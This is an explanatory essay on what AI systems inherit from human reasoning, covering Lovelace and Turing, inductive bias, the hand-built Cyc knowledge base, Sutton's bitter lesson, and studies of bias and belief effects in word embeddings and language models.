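# Does human-designed logic limit AI? What machine learning systems inherit from human reasoning

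## How human reasoning gets into a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. People design the chips and programming languages, write the algorithms, collect the examples from which a program learns, and decide what counts as a good result. Human-designed logic here means the rules, formal languages, algorithms and concepts that people build into a system or its training. The question is how much of human reasoning, including its concepts and errors, passes through that logic into what the machine learns, and whether it limits what the machine can do.

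The question is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculator of wheels and punched cards that he never finished. The engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote up Babbage's lectures in French, and in 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with long notes of her own. In the last note she warned against exaggerated hopes for the engine, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform".

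Lovelace denied that the engine could find a relation or a method that nobody had given it. That claim is narrower than its later fame suggests. She expected the engine to produce results that nobody had worked out, since people had to know only the series of operations, not the answer. She also thought that recasting mathematics for the engine would give people new insight into the subject.

### Turing's replies

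Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, took up the same idea in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, which the historian Jack Copeland reprints in *The Essential Turing*. He conceded part of it, agreeing that a machine that departs from its instructions has made a mistake. But he also imagined a machine whose instructions could sometimes modify themselves. After some time they might have changed beyond recognition and still do useful calculations, perhaps the ones the machine's makers wanted but much more efficiently, and nobody would have foreseen this progress when writing the original program. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil whose own work contributes more than his master's lessons did. He had no such machine to show, and he admitted that self-altering instructions alone do not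 achieve very much.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace's objection in several ways. One reply was that machines often surprised him. This does not settle much because, as he expected his critic to say, he may have been surprised only because he had guessed at the result in a hurry. He made a better point when he observed that people tend to assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and so they see no merit in merely working consequences out. He also applied the objection to people, asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles.

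Turing's most developed answer was the "child machine". He guessed that a program able to hold a conversation like an adult would need about a thousand million binary digits. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, even if they never had to discard any work. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, comparable to the mind of a child, and to educate it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learnt, alter it and try again. Part of the teaching would use reward and punishment. The machine would be built so that it was more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward, and less likely to repeat what it did before a punishment.

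Turing observed that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Lovelace's phrase about what "we know how to order" no longer fits, because the teacher knows how to order the learning but not the behavior that results.

### The argument from origin

Behind the modern versions of Lovelace's remark there is usually an argument with two premises:

1. Everything in an AI system comes from people.
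2. A system cannot exceed its source or depart from it.
3. So AI stays within human reasoning.

We will call the first line the origin premise and the second the ceiling premise. *From artificial to organic* (Ghimire and Ashkan, 2025) is a current statement of the origin premise. Ghimire and Ashkan, who work in neurosurgery, describe AI as a distillation of collective human intelligence: the data come from people, people design and tune the networks, and a language model's clever turns of phrase echo human writing. The paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. They do not go as far as the ceiling premise, since they allow that these systems find patterns that people might have missed. One can therefore accept nearly everything they say about where AI comes from without taking a view on how far it can go.

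Every AI system ultimately originates with people, but this does not necessarily mean that people supplied everything the system has learnt, just as a teacher does not supply every thought a former pupil has.

The ceiling premise fails as a general law because human reasoning also has a source. Natural selection, which does not reason, shaped human brains, and other people taught them. If nothing could exceed its source, there would be no human reasoning for a machine to inherit. This argument does not settle whether the premise holds for some kinds of system, such as those trained purely to copy. The premise also combines two claims, that a machine cannot exceed people and that it cannot depart from them. A machine exceeds people if it does better than they do, perhaps by the same methods, and departs from them if it works in another way, even if it performs worse.

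It is also unclear whose reasoning "human" refers to. In *Who is the human in the machine?*, Sutherlin (2023) argues that computer scientists modelled their machines on the minds of a fairly homogeneous group of researchers and subjects in the United States and western Europe, not on humanity in general. She cites psychological work on differences between cultures in memory, categories and the use of logic. In this commentary, she does not measure how much of that group's thinking ends up in any particular AI system. But her point makes the argument from origin harder to state, because the limit might be the reasoning of one person, of one culture, or of everyone whose work went into the data. A system could pass the lowest of these limits without coming near the highest.

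Analysing the words cannot settle any of this. At a discussion in Manchester in October 1949, the mathematician Max Newman told Michael Polanyi that logic could not solve the problem. He said it rested on a belief that machines cannot do anything radically new, and that this belief was "to be worked on experimentally". Copeland later edited the notes of the discussion as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*.

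Each premise calls for a different kind of experiment. To test the origin premise, researchers remove human material and see how much ability remains. For example, they train a game player without human games, train a language model to reason by reward instead of worked examples, or let a program search for the learning rule itself. To test whether a system can exceed its source, they do better to keep the human material and measure its level. They can then check whether a chess model trained only on the games of weaker players beats those players, or whether a language model trained only on text written up to a certain year arrives at later ideas. New proofs by machines raise the same issue, within a formal language that people fixed beforehand. It is harder to establish whether a system departs from human ways of thinking, because it can reach a right answer in many ways. Researchers have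 to look inside the network or study its mistakes. If a machine errs where people err, that suggests inheritance, though a shared difficulty in the task could produce the same pattern. Systems of hand-written rules provide the baseline, since researchers can read the human contribution directly.

### How a machine learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. An input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes a new list to the next layer. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside the network that stands for an input or a concept. To train the network, a program compares the output with a target, calculates what small change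 to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. People write this training procedure but do not write the weights it produces.

Turing anticipated the question of how a machine that always follows fixed rules can change its rules when it learns. He answered that the rules changed by learning are lesser ones, valid only temporarily, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the training procedure corresponds to the constitution and the weights to the ordinary laws.

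Two kinds of target matter most. In imitation learning, the target is an example of expert behaviour, usually human, such as the move a player made. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and those that earn more reward become more likely, much as Turing proposed for his child machine. In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Outside games, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program or person that checks whether an output is correct.

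A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to imitate a huge amount of mostly human-written text. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and to reason. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer.

### Five routes of inheritance

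Human reasoning can enter such a system in five ways. One is through the hardware and the formal language. Turing noted in 1947 that the language in which people instruct a computer is "a sort of symbolic logic", and the machine executes every instruction exactly as written. For example, a program that checks mathematical proofs accepts only statements in its formal system, a fixed language with axioms and rules of inference, and mathematicians chose those axioms.

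Writing knowledge in by hand is a more direct way to give a machine human reasoning. Turing considered giving the child machine a complete system of logical inference, with maxims to guide its use. One of his examples was "When Socrates is mentioned, use the syllogism in Barbara", where Barbara is the traditional name for the pattern "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Such a rule puts a piece of human reasoning into the machine in a form people can read. Researchers disagree about whether these rules help in the long run. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that rely on more computation have tended to do better.

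The learning method also contains human judgements, though they are less visible. *Position* (Lao, 2026) gives an example from computer vision. Engineers often decide that left and right are unimportant, and train an image network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same thing. This is sensible for cats and chairs but harmful for road signs, because a flipped arrow points the other way.

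Lao's main concern is the fourth route, data. Many image networks learn from pictures without labels, which researchers call "unsupervised" learning. But an object sits in the middle of a photograph because a photographer put it there, and the photograph is in the collection because somebody thought it worth including. As an illustration rather than a count, Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and "cup". Most of the tigers were centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right.

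Lao's figures for DINO, a family of networks that learn from unlabelled images, are more telling. Their scores on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose when pictures of single, central objects were added to the training set and fell when more generic pictures were added. Lao blames a clash between the new pictures and a training goal that assumes one main object per image. ImageNet itself favours single objects, so some of the drop may come from a training set that no longer resembled the test. On either reading, the networks had been relying on the way people take photographs, even though they learned without labels.

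The remaining route is people's choice of goal and of how to judge results. Somebody decides that a win at chess is worth one point and a loss nothing, or that graders should prefer polite answers. Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore argued for giving the machine other channels as well. The same limit means that a plain win-or-loss signal conveys what people want but almost nothing about how they would go about getting it.

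### Three senses of "limit"

People who say that human design limits AI may mean that it limits what a system can compute, what it tends to learn, or what it is rewarded for. A system can be limited in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a network trained to predict what pupils write in arithmetic tests may be able to represent correct addition, and may even learn it faster than it learns the pupils' mistakes, but it scores best by reproducing those mistakes. A larger computer would not help, because the limit comes from what the network is rewarded for.

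Of the limits on AI, people most often trace those on what a system can compute to the logic in its hardware. A chip consists of logic gates, tiny circuits that follow rules such as "give 1 only if both inputs are 1". The fact that each gate follows a logical rule doesn't mean that the whole computer must reason logically, or that it can never get beyond the logic that people put there. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out correctly but prints something false. A machine could type "0 = 1" repeatedly while every gate in it worked correctly.

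What a computer does depends on its program, and the range of possible programs is very wide. Turing's central result here is universality. Given enough storage and time, one digital computer can imitate any discrete-state machine, meaning any machine that jumps from one definite state to another, so nobody needs to build a new machine for each new process. In a letter to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which Copeland prints, Turing applied this to the brain. He wrote that the brain may well work by growing new connections between neurons, but that a computer could model this growth by changing only the data in its memory, not its wiring. Neural networks now run on ordinary chips in this way.

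The process a computer imitates need not resemble logical deduction. A computer can imitate a statistical process by drawing random numbers. Turing's example was the differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine whose answers vary slightly. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for the value of pi, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. A computer can also imitate chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow until they dominate. One such process starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Each step is elementary arithmetic, but the sequence as a whole is not an argument for anything. Two starting values that differ by one part in ten thousand typically lead to unrelated values after about fifteen steps. Because of rounding,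 the computer eventually loses the exact path, just as it could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it still produces the right kind of behaviour.

Turing proved that for any given machine, there are questions it cannot answer correctly, however long it runs. Gödel's theorem on unprovable statements is a related result. These limits on computation apply to a program whether a person wrote it or a training run produced it, so they are not evidence that machines inherit limits from people. Turing also pointed out that nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of them.

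### Why every learner needs a bias

This leaves what a system tends to learn, which for a mathematical reason must depend on something outside the data. Suppose two switches, A and B, control a lamp. A learner has seen three of the four possible switch settings and has to predict whether the lamp is lit in the fourth (1 means "up" for a switch and "lit" for the lamp).

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp, as observed | If the rule is "either switch" | If the rule is "exactly one switch" |
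|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | not seen | 1 | 0 |

Two switches allow sixteen possible rules for the lamp, and the three observations rule out fourteen. The other two fit the observations equally well but give different results for the one case not observed, so a guess about that case has to come from something other than the observations. Someone used to a staircase light, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, may well guess that the lamp goes dark, while someone thinking of a bell with two buttons will guess the opposite.

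Whatever leads a learner to choose one rule over another is an inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in a 1980 paper on the need for biases, where he counted as bias any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey). Bias in this sense is not a fault. As Riddle (1999) explains in a lecture note, a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying any case it has not seen. Her example is Candidate-Elimination, an early learning algorithm that could generalise only because it assumed that the answer was a conjunction, a rule of the form "this and that". But a bias also rules out some answers. On the lamp, Candidate-Elimination would have been left with no hypothesis, because neither surviving rule is a conjunction.

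David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs gets equal weight, all learning algorithms, including random guessing, do equally well on average on cases outside their training data. In the lamp example, if both rules are equally likely, every strategy is right half the time. More data does not remove the difficulty. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and after a learner has seen 1,000 of them, about 16.8 million different rules are still possible for the other 24.

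The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because some rules are more likely than others in the actual world. Nearby things tend to resemble each other, and causes tend to keep having the same effects. A learner whose bias suits these regularities will beat one whose bias does not, but it still needs the bias. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Buckner (2023) similarly argues that a mind with no structure at all would learn no more from experience than a rock would. On his reading, even the great empiricists, who held that knowledge comes from the senses, assumed some inborn machinery. Containing structure is therefore no objection to a supposedly "blank" AI system, since it needs some structure to learn.

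Some of that structure is plainly human, such as the decision to treat mirror images as the same or the habit of photographing cups from a certain side. Other parts seem to owe little to people. Lao himself insists that not every useful assumption is a human one, and mentions networks that learn depth from the geometry of a scene, or learn to separate objects because they move independently. People chose to use those regularities, but the regularities already existed in the world.

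Some biases fall in between, because people select them without understanding them. Turing compared making a child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and he recommended a random element in the learning. An engineer who tries a hundred designs and keeps the one with the best score can choose a design without knowing why it works, and the way it generalises may resemble nothing in the engineer's own thinking.

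## Cyc: reasoning rules written by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing human common sense in formal logic so that a machine could reason with it. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and led it for nearly forty years, running it from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. No one has made a fuller attempt to put human reasoning into a machine by hand.

### From expert systems to common sense

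Lenat wanted to fix a weakness of expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s. To build one, programmers questioned a specialist, such as a doctor or a chemist, and turned the answers into if-then rules. These programs often worked well within their specialty but gave absurd answers outside it. A medical program given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car may diagnose measles. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed this brittleness on a lack of general knowledge. When people run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on more general facts, such as that nothing can be in two places at once, but expert systems didn't contain such facts.

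Lenat had met a related problem with his 1976 program AM, the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. As Yuxi Liu recounts in *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, AM reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then ran out of things to find. Lenat later explained that AM had worked partly because it was written in Lisp, a programming language in which a small change to one mathematical function often gives another useful one. He also admitted that he had unknowingly built a good deal of elementary mathematics into AM through the way he programmed notions such as "similar to".

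His next program, EURISKO, could also change its own rules of thumb. It designed fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, although experienced players jeered at them. One of the rules it produced listed itself as a discoverer of every promising new conjecture. A program made of hand-written rules can evidently surprise its author. But EURISKO eventually stopped producing new ideas too, and its opponent in the 1981 final had designed a fairly similar fleet without using the program.

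Lenat concluded that a program must know a great deal before it can learn much more. He planned for about a decade of entering the initial knowledge by hand, after which Cyc would learn by reading and eventually by experiment.

The first encyclopedia article Lenat's team encoded was about coke, the fuel. The stated facts, that coke is grey, porous and mostly carbon, were easy to encode. The team then listed what the article left unstated: half a piece of coke is still coke, a fuel is usually used up, and nobody would make metal from ore and coke unless the metal were worth more. Encoding this kind of unwritten knowledge became the project's main work. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat and that you cannot remember events that have not happened yet.

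By then the team had entered about a million such assertions, which took a hundred person-years. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) report tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Liu puts the final count at about 30 million assertions and the spending at $200 million.

### One deduction and one exception

An assertion in Cyc is a statement in a logical language called CycL. Some assertions are plain facts, and others are rules with variables. "People love their children", for example, becomes

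∀x ∀y ((person(x) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or "for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y". The part of the program that combines assertions to reach new ones is the inference engine.

Lenat and Marcus work through a small case. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The engine can argue as follows:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the parent loves the girl.
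2. People who see an event know who is doing what, so the parent knows that the girl is walking.
3. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the parent is smiling.

The engine searches for this argument backwards, starting from the assumption that the parent is not smiling. It combines that assumption with the other statements, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the assumption is false. The method's great attraction is that people can inspect every inference. Here, inspection reveals that the list lacks a statement that the parent knows this step is the first, which a human reader assumes without noticing.

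Suppose the girl takes her first step towards the top of a staircase. Every statement in the list still holds, so the engine still concludes that the parent is smiling. Adding the exception "unless the child is in danger" would require further rules about attention and gates, because the parent may not have noticed the stairs, or there may be a closed gate in front of them.

Such repairs work badly in classical logic, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a new rule implies that the parent is not smiling, the system contains both that conclusion and the earlier one that the parent is smiling. Cyc therefore treats nearly all its assertions as true only by default. Its engine collects arguments for and against an answer and generally follows the more specific argument. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria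 speak mainly Basque, so the engine concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. This method handles only exceptions that somebody has written down, so it can't account for the staircase until somebody thinks to add it.

Cyc's other device is the context, or "microtheory", a bundle of assertions that share the same background assumptions. One of Lenat's rules was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. His team originally put all assertions into one pool, but later assigned each to one or more contexts, such as one in which everybody is healthy and sighted and the light is good. The engine can then return several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and none in the real world. But a person must choose the right context for every new assertion. Liu quotes a 2010 study in which this could take a trained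 specialist several minutes.

Two older problems lie behind these difficulties. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a logical account of an action has to include what the action does not change. The girl's step changes her position, but not her name or the colour of the walls. With 50 kinds of action and 100 properties, someone might have to write up to 5,000 such statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The qualification problem has been harder to solve, because the list of conditions under which an everyday rule holds has no natural end. McCarthy's example was a boat that can carry people across a river if it has oars, does not leak, and so on. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* reproduces a passage in which the writer David Auerbach considers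 the statement "Cats have four legs". He points out that some cats have lost a leg and a mutant might have five, and says that the work of stating rules together with their exceptions grew rapidly.

### How the authors' thinking shaped Cyc

A system like this can contain only what its authors can put into words. Lenat and Marcus concede that it may not be possible to express in English what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. The 1985 plan left out perceptual knowledge, such as visual scenes. Michael Polanyi had already argued that people in general know more than they can tell.

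The people who write the rules also have to choose the categories. To explain why anyone would tell Wellington that Napoleon was dead, Lenat and colleagues wrote out a tree of human goals. At the top were the preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being, with a list of "dreads" further down. They called the tree incomplete and naive, but it was the machine's theory of motivation. A Japanese project of the same period first divided everything into things with souls and things without, and put large trees in one group and small trees in the other. Lenat thought such choices mattered little, because the Japanese system only had to store twice the fact that trees need water. He was probably right that the extra storage mattered little. But a program with fixed categories will not discover that a different division would explain more.

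Some of Cyc's errors came more from its developers' circumstances than from their beliefs. An early version inferred that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because everyone it had data about was his friend.

Even the way Cyc searched for answers came to follow human experts. One general theorem prover could in principle derive every consequence of the assertions, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and around 2013 the team quietly switched it off. That left over 1,100 specialised reasoners, one of which recognises quadratic equations and applies the usual formula. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to people who did the task quickly and asked how they avoided such a long chain of reasoning. The team often turned the answer into another reasoner.

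Cyc could still infer facts that people had not told it. Its designers never entered the number of thumbs that Lincoln's great-grandmother had, but the engine could work it out. By adding one general rule to the biologists' classification of living things, they avoided entering about a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse". But Cyc reached every conclusion by applying rules people had written to statements people had written or checked.

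### The outcome

Lenat expected this dependence to end. According to Liu, he predicted around 1990 that Cyc would start to learn by reading in about 1995. In 1995 he had high hopes for the next ten years, and in 2001 he forecast that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. In 2016 he declared the system essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a partner company, Lucid, was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies.

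Liu finds no sign that Cyc ever began to learn independently, and judges that its known commercial uses needed only standard database and expert-system methods. Cyc had little influence outside Cycorp, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Because of that secrecy, and because Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, nobody outside the company can say exactly how well it reasoned. A defender could fairly reply that Cyc reached less than a third of the assertions Lenat thought necessary, but this also means that 2,000 person-years were not enough to write common sense down.

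### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This is satisfying and helps at first, but general methods overtake it in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper and they make better use of it. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how masters understand a position. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, instead used special hardware to run a massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, researchers in the 1970s built knowledge of words and the human vocal tract into their programs, but statistical models trained on recordings did better. In computer vision, engineers once designed programs to look for edges and other features they had chosen. Neural networks that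 learn features from examples replaced those programs.

These examples are a selection, and not all are clear-cut. Deep Blue searched by brute force, but it scored positions on thousands of features that its designers had chosen. The lesson is about how methods compete over time, and it does not imply that hand-written knowledge is useless when data or computing power is short, or that a learner can do without human design.

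The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the last point within days, in a reply called *A Better Lesson*. His main example was convolution, the technique behind the vision networks that Sutton praised. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over every part of a picture, so that it can recognise a cat wherever the cat appears. People designed this feature, and it greatly reduces how much the network has to learn. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit of an equally large layer takes 100 million weights, whereas one three-by-three filter takes nine. Brooks also argued that people still do much of the work in designing networks and collecting data, and that computing power would not go on getting cheaper at the old rate.

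Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. They disagree about whether such design will always be needed or only helps for a time. Later work on vision partly supports both views. In 2020, researchers at Google applied the transformer, the network design behind most language models, to images. The transformer has much less built-in knowledge of pictures than a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on a moderate amount of data and better when trained on a very large amount. More data had made up for much of the missing human design, though people had still designed the transformer.

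### Whether machines need built-in symbols

Unlike a statement such as "people love their children", convolution fixes how a network processes a picture without supplying facts about the world. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that a trustworthy machine also needs explicit knowledge and rules. In their view, language models produce plausible text that may not be correct. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also made a mistake when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Their explanation is that people rarely write such things down, so they seldom appear in training text.

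They propose combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's claims, supply reasons for them, and generate millions of common-sense statements for training. The model could translate English into CycL, a job that had always needed specialists. When they asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced something that looked like CycL but made the date the thing that touched the object. The evidence for the proposal consists of single examples like this one, from chatbots that newer models have long overtaken, and Lenat was describing his own product. Cyc's ability to show which assertions an answer rests on, and where they came from, does not depend on those examples.

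In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot behave systematically without symbols. They pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system that stores symbols and rules for combining them has this ability automatically, but the networks of the time did not.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that trained networks have largely closed this gap. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data, and such sentences mostly followed the rules of syntax. Researchers can also give small networks a preference for rule-like answers, the kind of inductive bias the lamp example required, by training them on a long series of small rule-learning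 tasks. The networks' behaviour is still not perfectly systematic. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can make a language model answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

Symbols still play a role in neural networks. Griffiths and colleagues note that a transformer lets information at one position in a text direct attention to another, which resembles the way a conventional program looks up an item in memory. More importantly, the networks learned their rule-like behaviour from data that symbolic systems had generated, such as human language and computer code. They now learn much of what Lenat's team tried to write by hand from their training data. But large language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on that little text are much less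 capable with language.

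## Language models and the reasoning errors they learn from text

Lenat's team chose every belief that went into Cyc, whereas developers filter a language model's training text but don't choose its beliefs one by one. The model can therefore learn prejudices and bad arguments from the same sentences that give it common sense. Researchers first measured this in a much simpler kind of system.

### Word associations

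A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, often about 300. A program derives these numbers from counts of which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

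In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used embeddings to repeat a series of psychological experiments. The originals used the Implicit Association Test, which times people while they sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosines. For a word *w*, a list *A* of pleasant words and a list *B* of unpleasant ones, they calculated

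s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

They then compared two lists of target words, such as flowers (*X*) and insects (*Y*). The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the only attribute words are "lovely" at (1, 0) and "nasty" at (0, 1).

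| Word | Embedding | Cosine with "lovely" | Cosine with "nasty" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| tulip | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| moth | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| wasp | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The arrow for "rose" has length 25, so its cosines are 24/25 and 7/25. The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.50, so d is about 1.76, close to the largest possible value of 2. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers regroup the target words in every possible way and count how often the difference is at least as large. Four words can be divided between the two lists in only six ways, one of which gives the observed difference, so the toy result could easily be luck. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, the probability was below one in ten million.

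Caliskan and colleagues used word embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. The embeddings linked flowers with pleasant words more strongly than they did insects, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on 32 people. They also linked European American names with pleasant words more strongly than African American names (1.41), and male names with careers and female names with family (1.81). The pleasantness result held for the names from a well-known hiring experiment, in which identical résumés received 50% more interview offers under European American names. Caliskan and colleagues caution that their effect sizes are not directly comparable with the human ones, because they measured effects across words rather than people.

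Some of these associations reflect facts about society. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States in 2015. An embedding stores such facts and prejudices in the same way, with nothing in its numbers to distinguish them.

A traditional association test also returns only a single effect size, which, as *ML-EAT* (2024) points out, does not show which group goes with which attribute. If the flowers in the toy example had scored 0.9 and 0.7 and the insects 0.3 and 0.1, d would rise to 1.90, even though the insects would also be closer to "lovely" than to "nasty".

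These embeddings are now mostly of historical interest. They give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model computes a new representation of a word for each context. A language model also answers questions, so researchers can give it the reasoning tests that psychologists give to people.

### Belief and logic

One of the most reliable findings of those tests is that people reason better when the right answer agrees with what they already believe. Psychologists call this a content effect. It is easy to see in syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of one that is valid but unbelievable:

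- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore whales walk.

The first premise is false, but the conclusion follows from the premises. The opposite case is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", where the conclusion is true but does not follow. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

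Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with language models on three tasks. They wrote new problems because a model might have memorised the answers to the classic ones, which appear in many articles and course notes. In the version of the study with human participants, they tested nearly a thousand people in the United Kingdom and five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2.

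The easiest task was simple inference, with questions such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?" People and models both did well, and the researchers detected no significant effect of content on accuracy. On syllogisms, however, people and all five models did better when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and this was their main error. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model answered largely by believability, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models were more sensitive to the logic.

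The third task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got abstract versions like this right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

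The models also did better on realistic rules, significantly so in three of the five, but their mistakes differed from people's. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, like D and 3. The models did this less often, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of this difference depends on how the researchers scored the answers. When they didn't correct for how likely each answer was in general, the models' errors sometimes looked more like people's.

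More surprisingly, the models were less confident on the inference and syllogism questions that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

The models in that study are old for this field. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer ones on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on problems where the two conflict. Twelve models had a positive gap, and the average over all 14 was about 11 percentage points. The gap was below 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 points in the weakest.

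The effect has therefore become very small in the best models, at least on this sort of problem, but the gap is an imperfect measure of belief bias for two reasons. A model that answers nearly everything correctly cannot have a large gap, even if it might show biases on harder questions. Also, half the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. A model that tends to reject statements containing nonsense words would appear biased by belief, even if its beliefs had no effect on its answers.

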